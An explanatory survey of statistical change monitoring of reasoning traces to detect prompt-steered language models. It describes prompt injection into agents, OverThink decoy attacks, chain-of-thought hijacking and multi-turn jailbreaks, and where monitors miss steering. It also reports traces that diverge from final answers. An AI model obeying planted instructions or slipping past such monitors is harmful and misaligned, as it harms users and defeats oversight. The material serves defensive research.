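# Detecting manipulated AI reasoning by monitoring reasoning traces for statistical change

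## How a prompt can steer a model's reasoning, and what a change monitor looks for

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer or takes an action. The trace depends on all of the model's input, so anyone who controls part of that input can try to steer the reasoning. Statistical change monitoring is one proposed way to detect this. The monitor measures some property of the trace, compares the result with values from normal traces, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. The idea comes from factories, where engineers have used control charts to watch production lines since the 1920s.

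### Reasoning traces and the numbers behind them

Steering a model's reasoning trace can change its answer because the model does part of its reasoning there. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers mostly reward the final answer rather than the text before it, so the model can use that text as working memory. On a hard enough task it has to, because in the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, a long series of dependent steps must pass through the written tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) observed this dependence directly in four open-source reasoning models. When they held a particular trace fixed, the model's choice between refusing and complying varied much less from run to run.

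Normal traces vary widely in length. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models several kinds of puzzle and counted the reasoning tokens. A Sudoku took 21,080 tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Part of the length comes from backtracking, where the model finds an error and returns to the last correct step. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not show users these raw tokens, so the provider, or someone running a model with downloadable weights, is best placed to run a monitor.

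A change monitor needs numbers to track, and the two obvious sources are the model's token probabilities and text embeddings. A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that appeared, then the perplexity of the passage is exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n), roughly the number of equally likely options at each step. Ten tokens with probability 0.5 each have a perplexity of 2. If one of those probabilities drops to 0.01, the perplexity rises to about 3. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between the embeddings of two consecutive sentences roughly measures how much the subject has changed.

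### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks on deployed models partly by who carries them out. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the user. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on what the model will produce, for example by framing the request as role-play or telling the model not to refuse. In the taxonomy, "direct prompt injection" refers only to attacks in which the user's instructions conflict with more trusted ones, such as those the application's designer placed before the conversation.

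In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker outside the conversation plants instructions in a web page, email or document and waits for the model to process it. This works because a language model receives data and instructions both as text, and nothing in the format firmly separates them. The user is often the victim. Researchers who study agents commonly call the attack simply "prompt injection".

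Agents are the most exposed to this kind of steering. An agent is software that calls a model in a loop. The model outputs a request to use a tool, and the software runs it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes how the result then enters the model's next input as an observation. Hostile text can therefore arrive partway through a task that began normally, and the model generates more reasoning with that text in its input.

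### What steering looks like in a trace

In the simplest case, the reasoning changes abruptly. An agent paying a bill reads a document with a planted instruction, and its trace switches to the attacker's task. Sometimes the trace includes the reason for the switch, as in Korbak and colleagues' example of an agent explaining that it is transferring money because a website instructed it to.

The best measurements so far suggest that the turn is often less abrupt than this. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed episodes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, office and travel tasks, up to the moment when the agent reads the injection, then reran the rest many times. The more the reruns agreed, the more of the outcome was already determined at that moment. For the model Qwen3-8B, reading the injection accounted for 91% of the variance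 in outcomes with reasoning switched off and 62% with it on. On the banking tasks with reasoning on, the figure was 66%. The researchers then cut those traces partway and resampled the remainder, and found that the share already determined rose gradually, to 78% after the first 30% of the reasoning, 84% at the halfway mark and 87% at 70%. For the larger Qwen3-14B, it changed little between 30% and 50% of the reasoning, then rose sharply before 70%.

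In this experiment, most of the banking runs that complied with the injection discussed it early in the trace, but so did nearly half of those that resisted. A visible change of subject may therefore show a monitor only that the injection has entered the reasoning, not that the agent will comply. In the first half of one run's trace, the agent searched for last month's bill, concluded that the user's message was unclear, and never mentioned a password or the planted text. It then followed the injection and changed the account password, as it did in all four reruns from that halfway point.

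OverThink, an attack by Kumar and colleagues, runs up the victim's computing bill by lengthening a model's reasoning without changing its answer. It hides a decoy problem in material that the model retrieves, with a pretext for solving it first, and the model works through the decoy before answering the user's question. Asked in what year a human first landed on Mars, a model normally used 384 tokens before replying that nobody has. With a decoy in the retrieved article, it used 10,624 and gave an equally correct reply. On three sets of questions, the largest increases were 13, 46 and 12 times. Under attack, OpenAI's o1 produced traces of roughly 7,100 to 7,700 tokens on every dataset, so the ratio reached 46 where its ordinary traces were shortest, at about 160 tokens. A trace of 7,400 tokens is unremarkable for a hard puzzle and looks unusual only when compared with other traces for easy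 questions.

Newer models are still vulnerable. Under attack, Claude 3.7, from February 2025, produced about 1,700 reasoning tokens, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, produced about 3,900. Three commercial and open-source filters for hostile prompts flagged none of the decoys. Kumar and colleagues point out that the trace openly shows the model solving the decoy. They suggest monitoring the trace as a defence but did not test it.

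Attackers can also use long reasoning to get a model to comply with a harmful request. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models work through long, harmless puzzles before reaching the harmful request. The attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on four commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. In open-source models, they found that the internal signal associated with refusal weakened as the trace grew. The trace in such an attack is mostly harmless text, and its length helps the attack work.

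Pressure can also build up over many turns of conversation. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes Crescendo, an attack that escalates a series of innocuous requests so that no single turn looks unsafe. The pressure can also be plain insistence. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), researchers challenged a model's answers for eight rounds, with lines such as "Are you sure?" and claims that most people disagree. A separate model read only the trace and named the answer that the reasoning supported. Sometimes the reasoning still supported the original answer even though the final answer had changed. A monitor that looks only at traces could miss that change. This is part of the wider problem of faithfulness, the degree to which a trace states what produced the answer.

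### Three different monitoring problems

These attacks leave their marks in different places, and "detecting a change" can mean three separate things.

A monitor can treat a single trace as a sequence of measurements and search for a change point, where the distribution of those measurements shifts. InertiaGuard, the detector in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026), takes a similar approach. It cuts a trace at sentence boundaries and computes the probability the model assigns to each possible answer at each cut. It then checks every stretch between two cuts for a change in those probabilities that is disproportionate to the uncertainty within that stretch. It sets its threshold using 50 clean traces from the same model and dataset. InertiaGuard targets hijackings caused by a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker has built into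 the model itself, so its results apply to prompt attacks only by analogy.

Within-trace detection is harder because healthy reasoning also changes direction. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies such shifts in ordinary traces, and counts one when the text contains an explicit cue of reconsideration and also materially revises the earlier plan. Both a model that replaces a failed method with another and a model that drops the user's task for the attacker's will meet that definition.

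Alternatively, a monitor can compare a whole trace with a baseline, a sample of normal traces from similar tasks. It checks whether the trace's length, average perplexity or another summary statistic falls outside the range expected from the baseline. The order of events within the trace matters less. This comparison is well suited to detecting OverThink.

The last option is to watch for drift across many sessions. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes scoring each completed interaction and monitoring the scores for a lasting shift, which might come from a model update, a new population of users or an attack campaign. Some attacks may be detectable only by linking sessions. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, describe attackers who split a harmful task across independent sessions and combine the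 outputs elsewhere. The survey's case for linking sessions to catch these split attacks rests on analysis, as its experiments cover attacks within a single conversation.

Drift monitoring is poor at detecting isolated steered sessions. If an attacker steers one session in a thousand and raises its score by three standard deviations, the average over all sessions rises by only three thousandths of a standard deviation.

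### Traces steered from the first token

The choice among these comparisons matters most when the steering begins before the trace does. Suppose a monitor scores every sentence, and normal sentences average 2.0 while steered ones average 2.6 (the numbers are invented). If steering starts halfway through the trace, a test that compares the two halves finds a gap of 0.6. If it starts at the first sentence, both halves average 2.6 and the test finds no gap, even though every sentence is steered.

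A change-point test generally looks for a position that splits a sequence into two parts with different distributions. A trace steered uniformly from the start has no such position. It is as homogeneous as a normal trace, so the test's detection rate falls to about its false alarm rate. Detecting this steering requires a normal baseline, here 2.0, taken from comparable traces or earlier sessions.

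A chart that runs along a trace token by token is a within-trace test only if its reference value comes from that same trace, which is easy to overlook in practice. A CUSUM chart, which adds up deviations from a reference, can alarm on a trace steered from its first token if the reference comes from a baseline of normal traces. If the reference comes from the opening of the same trace, the chart will not alarm, because the steered opening is its standard for normal.

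This case is common, because a user who types a jailbreak does so before the model writes anything. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in distilled models (models trained on another model's outputs), small differences in the opening sentence of the trace can fully determine whether the model refuses. The outcome may therefore be settled well before a within-trace test has collected enough sentences to compare.

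An injection into an agent creates a change point in the reasoning over the whole task, at the step where the agent reads the hostile text. A monitor can use this change point if it keeps the reasoning from earlier steps. But the reasoning written straight after the agent reads the text is exposed to the injection from its first token, so a monitor that starts afresh at each step has no earlier reasoning to compare it with and can use only the gradual formation of the decision. OverThink can even reverse the usual order of normal and abnormal reasoning. When the planted text tells the model to solve the decoy first, the trace may start with the decoy and return to the user's question later, so the change point comes before the normal part.

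The drift comparison has the same problem. If an attack was already under way when the operator collected the reference sessions, the monitor compares later sessions against attacked behaviour.

### The idea from the factory, and what it assumes

Walter Shewhart, who invented the control chart at Bell Labs, observed that every process varies. As IEEE's *Control charts* summarises, he distinguished common-cause variation, which is inherent and stable, from special-cause variation, which has an identifiable source that somebody can correct. A control chart plots a measurement over time, with a centre line at the process average and limits usually set three standard deviations above and below it. Engineers treat points inside the limits as ordinary noise and look for a cause when a point falls outside them.

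When statistical process control is applied to reasoning, the sentence or the trace replaces the manufactured part, a number such as perplexity replaces the part's diameter, and an adversarial prompt is one of several special causes. Xie makes the general case for monitoring deployed language models this way, but without experiments on steered traces. One weakness of the analogy is that a machine tool makes the same part all day, whereas a model goes from a Sudoku to a question about Mars, so much of its common-cause variation comes from differences in what people ask.

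A change monitor can detect steering only if steering alters the distribution of something the monitor measures. If the measurement has the same distribution in normal and steered traces, no rule based on it can flag steered traces more often than normal ones. Steering may leave that distribution unchanged, because an attacker wants a particular action or answer, and an unusual-looking trace is at most a by-product.

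Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a CUSUM change monitor on attacks that split a harmful goal across four ordinary-sounding conversation turns. They scored each turn for harmfulness and ran the monitor on the scores. The theory behind the monitor requires scores to drift downwards in innocent conversation and upwards once an attack begins, but the attacks mostly did not produce the upward drift. The monitor caught 12.11% of the successful jailbreaks.

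That is a bad result for change monitoring, but it leaves open whether monitoring reasoning traces would work. Pratap and colleagues scored the conversation, where the attacker writes half the text and can keep it bland. The attacker controls the trace only indirectly, because the model writes it. In OverThink, the decoys easily passed the prompt filters, yet the reasoning that followed grew many times longer. The assumption seems to fail for some attacks and measurements and hold for others, so it needs testing each time.

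### Reading for meaning, and ways to be wrong

The more familiar kind of trace monitor evaluates the meaning of a trace. Korbak and colleagues define a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's trace, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. It is usually a second language model instructed on what to look for. A change monitor detects departures from the usual without assessing whether they are harmful.

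Monitors that read for meaning and monitors that look for statistical change should fail on different cases. The first kind will notice a sentence that attributes a bank transfer to a website's instructions, but one such sentence in a hundred barely changes a statistical average. When a model solves a decoy problem, the trace contains nothing harmful to read, but its length reveals the decoy. Jia and colleagues ran six monitors that read for meaning on the password-change trace, and all six scored its first half near zero. They didn't run a change-point test on it, so it is unknown whether one would have detected the wandering.

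A change monitor can make two basic errors, false alarms and misses, and it can also detect a change too late. A false alarm is an alarm on normal reasoning. Teaching material from Auburn University describes the factory version, in which a point falls outside the limits and the operator looks for a special cause but finds none. A miss is a steered trace that passes without an alarm. For a given measurement and chart, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses.

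Detection delay is the time from the change to the alarm. In Xie's notation, the monitor computes a statistic after each observation and raises its alarm at the first time τ when the statistic exceeds a threshold b. If the change happened at κ, the delay is τ − κ. For example, if steering begins at token 400 and the alarm comes at token 520, the delay is 120 tokens. An alarm at token 300 of the same trace would be a false alarm, even though steering begins later.

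With a chatbot, a modest delay in detection may do no harm, because the operator can still withhold the answer, but an agent acts as it works. When Jia and colleagues switched reasoning off, 29% of the banking episodes in which the agent complied had it doing so in the same step in which it read the injection, leaving no reasoning for a trace monitor to check. With reasoning on, a monitor had more time, but not much. The stronger meaning-based monitors could tell complying from resisting runs of the same banking task reasonably well (an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing) only after 1,024 tokens, and the median trace ended at 1,432.

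## Choosing what to measure in a trace

A control chart plots numbers, so anyone building a monitor must choose which number to compute from the trace. One trace can yield a probability for every token, a distance for every pair of sentences, or a single length for the whole text. Several possible measures require data that most customers of a model cannot get.

### Who can see what

Anthropic's customers get at most a summary of the raw trace, according to the company's developer guide, *Thinking*, as of November 2026. A different model writes the summary, and the newer models leave it out by default. The response also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer sends back on later turns but cannot read. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* described much the same arrangement in mid-2026. By contrast, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an interface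 that returns the chain of thought as text alongside the answer.

The length of a trace can still be measured almost everywhere. OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens with each response. Anthropic bills the full reasoning as output, so a customer can estimate its length by subtracting the visible answer's tokens from the billed output tokens. Token probabilities are harder to get. In July 2025, Microsoft listed them among the features that OpenAI's reasoning models did not support on its Azure cloud service.

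| Who runs the monitor | Length | Text | Token probabilities | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | Reported or estimated | Summary at most | No | No |
| A customer of DeepSeek | Yes | Full trace | By rescoring the text with another model | No |
| The provider, or anyone running an open-weight model | Yes | Full trace | Yes | Yes |

A summary is a poor substitute for the trace in this kind of monitoring. The summarising model chooses the words and sentence lengths, so the summary's perplexity reveals little about the original reasoning. The summary probably keeps the main topics, so embeddings are still of some use, but it may omit a brief detour.

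### Token probabilities

The surprisal of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token before producing it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. The entropy at a position is −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v that could come next, and it measures how uncertain the model was before it picked one. If the model puts 0.99 on one token and 0.01 on another, the entropy is only 0.06, but the surprisal is 4.6 if the unlikely token appears. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so recording them adds almost no overhead.

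Surprisal and entropy can miss steering because the attacker's text is already in the model's input when the model computes them. When a model samples from its own distribution, its surprisal averages out to its entropy, whether or not anyone has steered it. A model can follow a planted instruction with high confidence, in which case neither number rises. The operator could rescore the finished trace with the suspect document removed from the input, which should raise the surprisal of any sentence that depends on that document. This takes a second pass over the trace, and the operator has to know which document to remove.

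Averaging also hides short events. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, got the most information from the lowest log-probability in each reasoning step:

s_k = min log p(w_j | w_1, …, w_{j−1}, x), taken over the tokens j in step k,

where x is the prompt. Suppose a step has 40 tokens, each with probability 0.9. If one of them falls to 0.01, the step's perplexity moves from 1.11 to only 1.24, while the minimum drops from −0.11 to −4.6. The drawback is that a long step has more chances to contain an unlikely token, so the minimum partly measures step length.

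### Scores from a verifier model

A verifier is a second model that reads the prompt and the trace so far and returns a score, such as the probability that the work is correct or that the content is safe. It needs the full text and an extra model run at every step.

Schirmer and colleagues compared how well verifier scores and token log-probabilities detect wrong solutions to mathematics problems, rather than attacks. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from the MATH dataset and got 26% right. The simplest monitor raised an alarm at the first step whose score fell below a threshold, which the researchers set using labelled examples to limit false alarms to a target rate. With that target near 30%, monitors caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions when they used verifier scores and about half when they used log-probabilities. Measures based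 on the whole token distribution did no better than log-probabilities.

That is a large gap, but the verifier's developers had trained it to grade mathematical steps, which was exactly the task, and a steering monitor would lack that advantage. A steered trace may contain no mistakes. When OverThink's decoy gets a model to solve a puzzle, a mathematics verifier would presumably give the correct steps high scores. Low confidence is also a more natural sign of a weak model making mathematical errors than of a model following the wrong person's instructions. The comparison shows that signals like confidence can be much worse than purpose-built ones, but not how either would rank on prompt-steered reasoning.

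The fit between verifier and task also mattered in the same researchers' tests on harmful content. A verifier trained on the same kind of data caught nearly all the harmful responses. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, caught less than 80% of them in conversations where people had tried to provoke a model.

For hijacked agents, the quality of the verifier matters just as much. Jia and colleagues used resampling to estimate how well an ideal reader of the first 30% of the reasoning could distinguish runs that complied with a planted instruction from runs that resisted it, when both started from the same point. On the banking tasks, the ideal reader's AUROC was 0.78. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model with its reasoning switched off read the same text and scored at chance (0.50 and 0.53), even though the researchers told them what the planted instruction was. Stronger models came much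 closer to the ideal reader's score.

Simulating actions scored best in that study. The researchers sampled four continuations from the current point in the trace and had a judge model check whether the resulting tool calls followed a planted instruction. With GPT-5 as the judge, this method came within 0.04 of the ideal reader on average in every setting. It also caught the password change that all six text-reading monitors missed. However, each check requires four continuations and four judgements, and simulating an agent that acts over several turns requires a sandboxed copy of its environment.

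### Length

Trace length is the number of tokens the model writes before its answer. Step length is the number of tokens in one step, and steps are usually separated by blank lines. Both take very little compute to measure. Length is the obvious choice for detecting the OverThink attack, which multiplies it.

Length is a much weaker signal when the attacker swaps one action for another of similar difficulty. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, runs that complied with the injection reasoned longer than runs that resisted from the same starting point, but length alone separated them with an AUROC of only 0.63. That figure overstates what a live monitor could achieve, because it uses the final length, and partway through a trace the monitor has only the token count so far. It can flag a trace that has run too long before the trace ends, but it can't tell that a trace is too short until then.

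### Embeddings and cosine distance

The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine distance, 1 − (u·v)/(‖u‖‖v‖), which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. A monitor can compute it between neighbouring sentences, which shows sudden changes of subject, or between each sentence and the user's request, which shows how far the reasoning is from the task. The second comparison uses a reference outside the trace, so it can still work when an injection has shaped the reasoning from the first word. Both need the text and a small encoder model. They are likely to miss steering that stays on topic, because a plan to pay the March bill has nearly the same embedding whichever account number it contains.

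Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, applied cosine distance to prompts. They took attack emails from a public prompt-injection contest and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each one without the attack. They also made pairs in which both emails were clean, and trained four encoders to tell the two kinds of pair apart. On 51,603 test pairs, half of them containing an attack, the detector measured the distance within each pair and flagged the large ones:

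| Encoder | Accuracy | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 90.75% | 81.78% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.32% | 94.75% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.55% | 94.45% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 95.46% | 94.52% | 2.2% |

The abstract claims accuracy above 93% with false alarms below 3%, but this is true only for Mistral and Qwen2, not for the other two models. "Zero-shot" is also an overstatement, because the encoders were trained on labelled attacks.

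The design makes these numbers hard to apply to reasoning traces. The detector compares each suspect email with a clean version of itself, but a live monitor has no clean version of the trace. The threshold was also meant to flag about half of all pairs, which happened to be the share of attacks in the test. And in four of the five example pairs in the appendix, the "clean" email still asks the assistant to send the attacker's message. The rewriting removed the shouting, fake system markers and scrambled text around the request. The distance may therefore reflect how an attack is presented more than its purpose, and those surface features may never appear in the model's reasoning.

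### Hidden states

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long vector called a hidden state. A linear probe turns this vector, h, into a probability, σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1 and training on labelled examples sets w and b. Probes add little computation because the model has already computed h. They require access to the model's internals and labelled data from that same model, and they can miss steering that differs from their training examples.

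Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for signatures of jailbreaks in eight open models. They stacked the hidden states for many prompts into a three-dimensional array, indexed by prompt, token position and vector component. They then reduced each prompt to 20 numbers using a tensor decomposition, which finds a few patterns shared across the array. Classifiers trained on those numbers separated jailbreaks from ordinary prompts well in all eight models, starting in the early layers.

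The paper's headline figures come from a different experiment, on blocking attacks. The researchers took a Llama model with its safety training removed and skipped the layers that carried the strongest jailbreak signal. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting garbled output as a success, and left the replies to 94 of 100 ordinary prompts intact. All of this concerns prompts, before any reasoning starts. The jailbreaks in the training and test sets came from the same public collection. They were mostly role-play and orders to ignore the rules, and none had been optimised by a computer.

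Work on agents is a little closer to reasoning. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether an agent had just read an injection, and reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98. Jia and colleagues used probes to predict compliance from the first 20% of the reasoning, but the probes did no better than a simple classifier based on word frequencies, so the internal signal gave no earlier warning than the text.

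### What disturbed reasoning looks like

None of this establishes that a disturbance measurably changes the reasoning itself. The most direct evidence comes from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026). The researchers collected correct traces from nine open reasoning models, cut each trace at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, altered the text there and let the model continue.

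The study tested seven alterations. Two were benign: a correct step written by another model, and a paraphrase of the reasoning so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were adversarial: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the start of a chain of thought about an unrelated topic. The models usually recovered and reached the right answer.

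The recovery showed in the text as a brief burst of doubt. The researchers had a language model label each of the next 20 sentences as expressing doubt ("Wait, that's not quite right") or not. In undisturbed traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The rate jumped after every alteration except the paraphrase, most of all after noise and adversarial text, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Such a burst would barely change a whole-trace average. If doubt rose to 60% for five sentences of a 100-sentence trace (an invented but plausible burst), the trace's overall rate would go from 15.3% to 17.5%. A chart that follows the trace sentence by sentence is more likely to detect the burst.

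Paraphrasing instead lowered doubt, to 7.6%, because it removed the hedges from the text and the models continued in the same assured style. It also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other alteration. A monitor that alarms only when doubt rises would miss paraphrasing, so a chart of doubt needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

Trace length also changed, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the rest of the trace by 53% in one model and 665% in another. Paraphrasing shortened traces in seven models and more than tripled their length in the other two. Even a correct, harmless step made Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus write about five times as much.

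Von Recum and colleagues edited the traces directly, which a prompt attacker cannot do, and the models they studied mostly recovered from the edits. Traces that ended in a correct answer contained slightly more doubt, which suggests that doubt is partly a sign of recovery and that a successful attack may produce less of it.

### Does the signal move more under steering than between tasks?

A detector can score well on a benchmark by picking up features that merely accompany an injection, so a good score does not settle which signal to use. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, retested the probe method of Dong and colleagues on six open models. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00 on the standard test, but a classifier that used only seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output, scored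 0.91 to 0.98 without examining the model. In AgentDojo, the benchmark used for both results, injections appear at predictable moments and usually make the tool output longer.

Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. In applications seen in training, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices that used the attack's formatting. Adding twins and harmless notices to the training data cut those rates to 17% and 11%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and 82% in applications not seen in training. The same training data also reduced false alarms on formatted notices for a filter that read only the text of the tool output, so the benefit is not limited to probes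 that read hidden states.

The same comparison works for any signal computed from a trace. Run a set of tasks with and without the attack, and take the average difference between each steered trace and its twin. Then divide by the standard deviation of the signal across ordinary tasks:

R = (average of steered − twin) / (standard deviation across ordinary traces)

A second set of runs should contain harmless text of similar length in the same place as the attack, because harmless text can also change a trace. Von Recum and colleagues found that an irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph lengthened traces far more than an invented fact did, although only the invented fact was meant to mislead. Each task also needs several runs, and those in which the agent complied should be analyzed separately from those in which it resisted. Jia and colleagues found that, with reasoning on, two runs of the same attacked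 task agreed on whether the agent complied only 65% to 94% of the time. Jailbreaks are harder to test this way, because deleting the attack from the user's message often changes the request itself.

Suppose that average surprisal varies across ordinary tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that an attack raises it by 0.1 (both numbers are invented). R is then 0.33. If clean and attacked traces both follow normal distributions with that spread, the AUROC is about 0.59, only slightly better than guessing, even if the attack raises surprisal in every matched pair. Within one narrow kind of task, the standard deviation might be only 0.05, and the same attack would give an R of 2 and an AUROC of about 0.92.

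## Building a baseline of normal reasoning

Computing R requires estimating its denominator, the spread of ordinary traces, from a sample. Engineers call this work Phase I. They check that the process was stable while they collected the data, estimate its average and spread, and set the chart's limits. In Phase II, they compare new measurements with those limits. *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring* (Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues, 2014) quotes Shewhart's view that choosing the sample is usually the hardest job.

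### Which traces to collect, and how to group them

A baseline should cover the tasks the model does in practice, over a period long enough to include slow variation as well as daily noise. A developer can easily keep attacks out of its own test prompts, but those prompts may not resemble what users send. Production logs record real requests, including any attacks. *ATLAS* (2026) describes how the Chinese delivery company Meituan keeps about 1,000 examples from its logs for each signal, taken from the previous six months and sampled by type of business, complexity of the request and kind of interaction. Meituan uses these examples to calibrate language models that judge its agents, but the same sampling plan would suit a control chart.

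If all the traces go into one pool, a change in what users ask can look like a change in how the model reasons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of an assistant's traces answer lookup questions and average 500 tokens, while 20% solve maths problems and average 3,000. A chart of the average over 100 traces is centred on 1,000 tokens. If the standard deviations within the two groups are 150 and 600 tokens, the chart's upper limit, set three standard errors above the centre, is about 1,310. When maths rises to 40% of the traffic during exam season, the average climbs to 1,500 and triggers an alarm, although the model reasons about each kind of question as before. With the original mix of questions, an attack that adds 5,000 tokens to one trace in ten produces the same average.

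| | Lookup average | Maths average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| More maths questions | 500 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Attack on one trace in ten | 1,000 | 3,500 | 1,500 |

Separate charts for the two groups stay flat in the first case and rise in the second. Grouping also makes unusual individual traces easier to spot. A 3,000-token trace is less than two standard deviations above the pooled average, but almost 17 above the average for a lookup question. Jones-Farmer and colleagues similarly recommend that when several machines make the same part, factories chart each machine's output before it is mixed with the rest.

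Difficulty also matters within a task, but its effect is hard to separate from that of length. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) tracked models' hidden states as they reasoned about 1,500 programming, mathematics and logic problems. It measured how direct each path was by dividing the straight-line distance from start to finish by the distance travelled. Harder problems seemed to produce less direct paths, but they also produce longer traces, which automatically score as less direct. After the researchers corrected for length, harder problems had more direct paths in all three subjects. Length also affects simpler measurements. *PEAR* (2025) found that longer responses tend to have higher average entropy.

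An operator can make the same kind of correction by fitting

x = a + b log N + residual,

where x is the measurement and N is the trace's length, and then charting the residual. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, advise fitting such a model on one part of the baseline and setting the limits on another. The correction also removes whatever effect an attack has through length, so length needs its own chart.

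*Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that reasoning length followed difficulty only on problems close to the training data, so length is an unreliable way to group traces by difficulty. Grouping by length would also put an OverThink trace among the hard puzzles, where it would look normal. The groups should depend on something known before the reasoning starts, such as the application or the user's request. Grouping by request still gives a jailbreaker some influence over the choice of group, because the jailbreaker writes the request.

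### How many traces

Every estimate from a baseline has sampling error, and control charts are surprisingly sensitive to it. In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) studied a CUSUM chart that, if the true mean were known, would have an average run length of 100 on normal data, meaning that it would raise a false alarm after 100 observations on average. When they estimated the mean from a baseline, the average run length varied substantially from one baseline to the next, even when each baseline had 1,000 observations.

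According to a standard approximation for their chart, the average run length falls to about 64 with a baseline of 100 observations, and to about 86 with 1,000, if the estimated mean is one standard error too low. If the estimated mean is one standard error too high, the average run length rises to about 162 and 116 respectively, and the chart takes longer to detect a real change.

Gandy and Kvaløy's remedy is to raise the threshold by an amount that depends on the baseline's uncertainty. They draw many samples from the baseline, each the same size as the original, and calculate how far the threshold set from each sample falls short of the threshold required. Raising the original threshold enough to cover 90% of these shortfalls gives an average run length of at least 100 with roughly 90% probability. It also modestly increases detection delay.

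For measurements with a skewed distribution, Zwetsloot and colleagues advise setting limits at percentiles instead of three standard deviations. Extreme percentiles need a lot of data. One way to see this is through the conformal p-value, which Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, define as

p = (1 + number of baseline cases scoring at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1),

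where n is the size of the baseline. The smallest possible value is 1/(n + 1). A monitor that flags a trace when p is at most 1% therefore needs at least 99 baseline traces, and one that uses 0.1% needs 999. That applies to each group separately, so twelve groups at 0.1% need nearly 12,000 traces. Finer groups make for fairer comparisons, but each has less data.

### Keeping attacks out of the sample

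Attacks in the baseline make later attacks look more normal. For example, a baseline could contain five traces on easy questions, with lengths of 350, 380, 395, 410 and 10,624 tokens. The last is the OverThink trace about the Mars landing, and the others are invented. The attack raises the mean to 2,432 tokens and the standard deviation to 4,580, so it is only 1.79 standard deviations above the mean.

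Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, recommend replacing the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation:

MAD = 1.4826 × median of |xᵢ − median(x)|

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. In the example, the median is 395 and the MAD is about 22, which puts the attack 460 MADs above the median. A single extreme value can shift the mean or the standard deviation by any amount, but the median and the MAD stay bounded even when almost half the sample is contaminated.

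A larger baseline doesn't solve the problem if the share of attacks in it stays the same. If a tenth of the traces are attacks with the same value, that value can't be more than three standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is, so the usual three-sigma limits wouldn't flag any of them.

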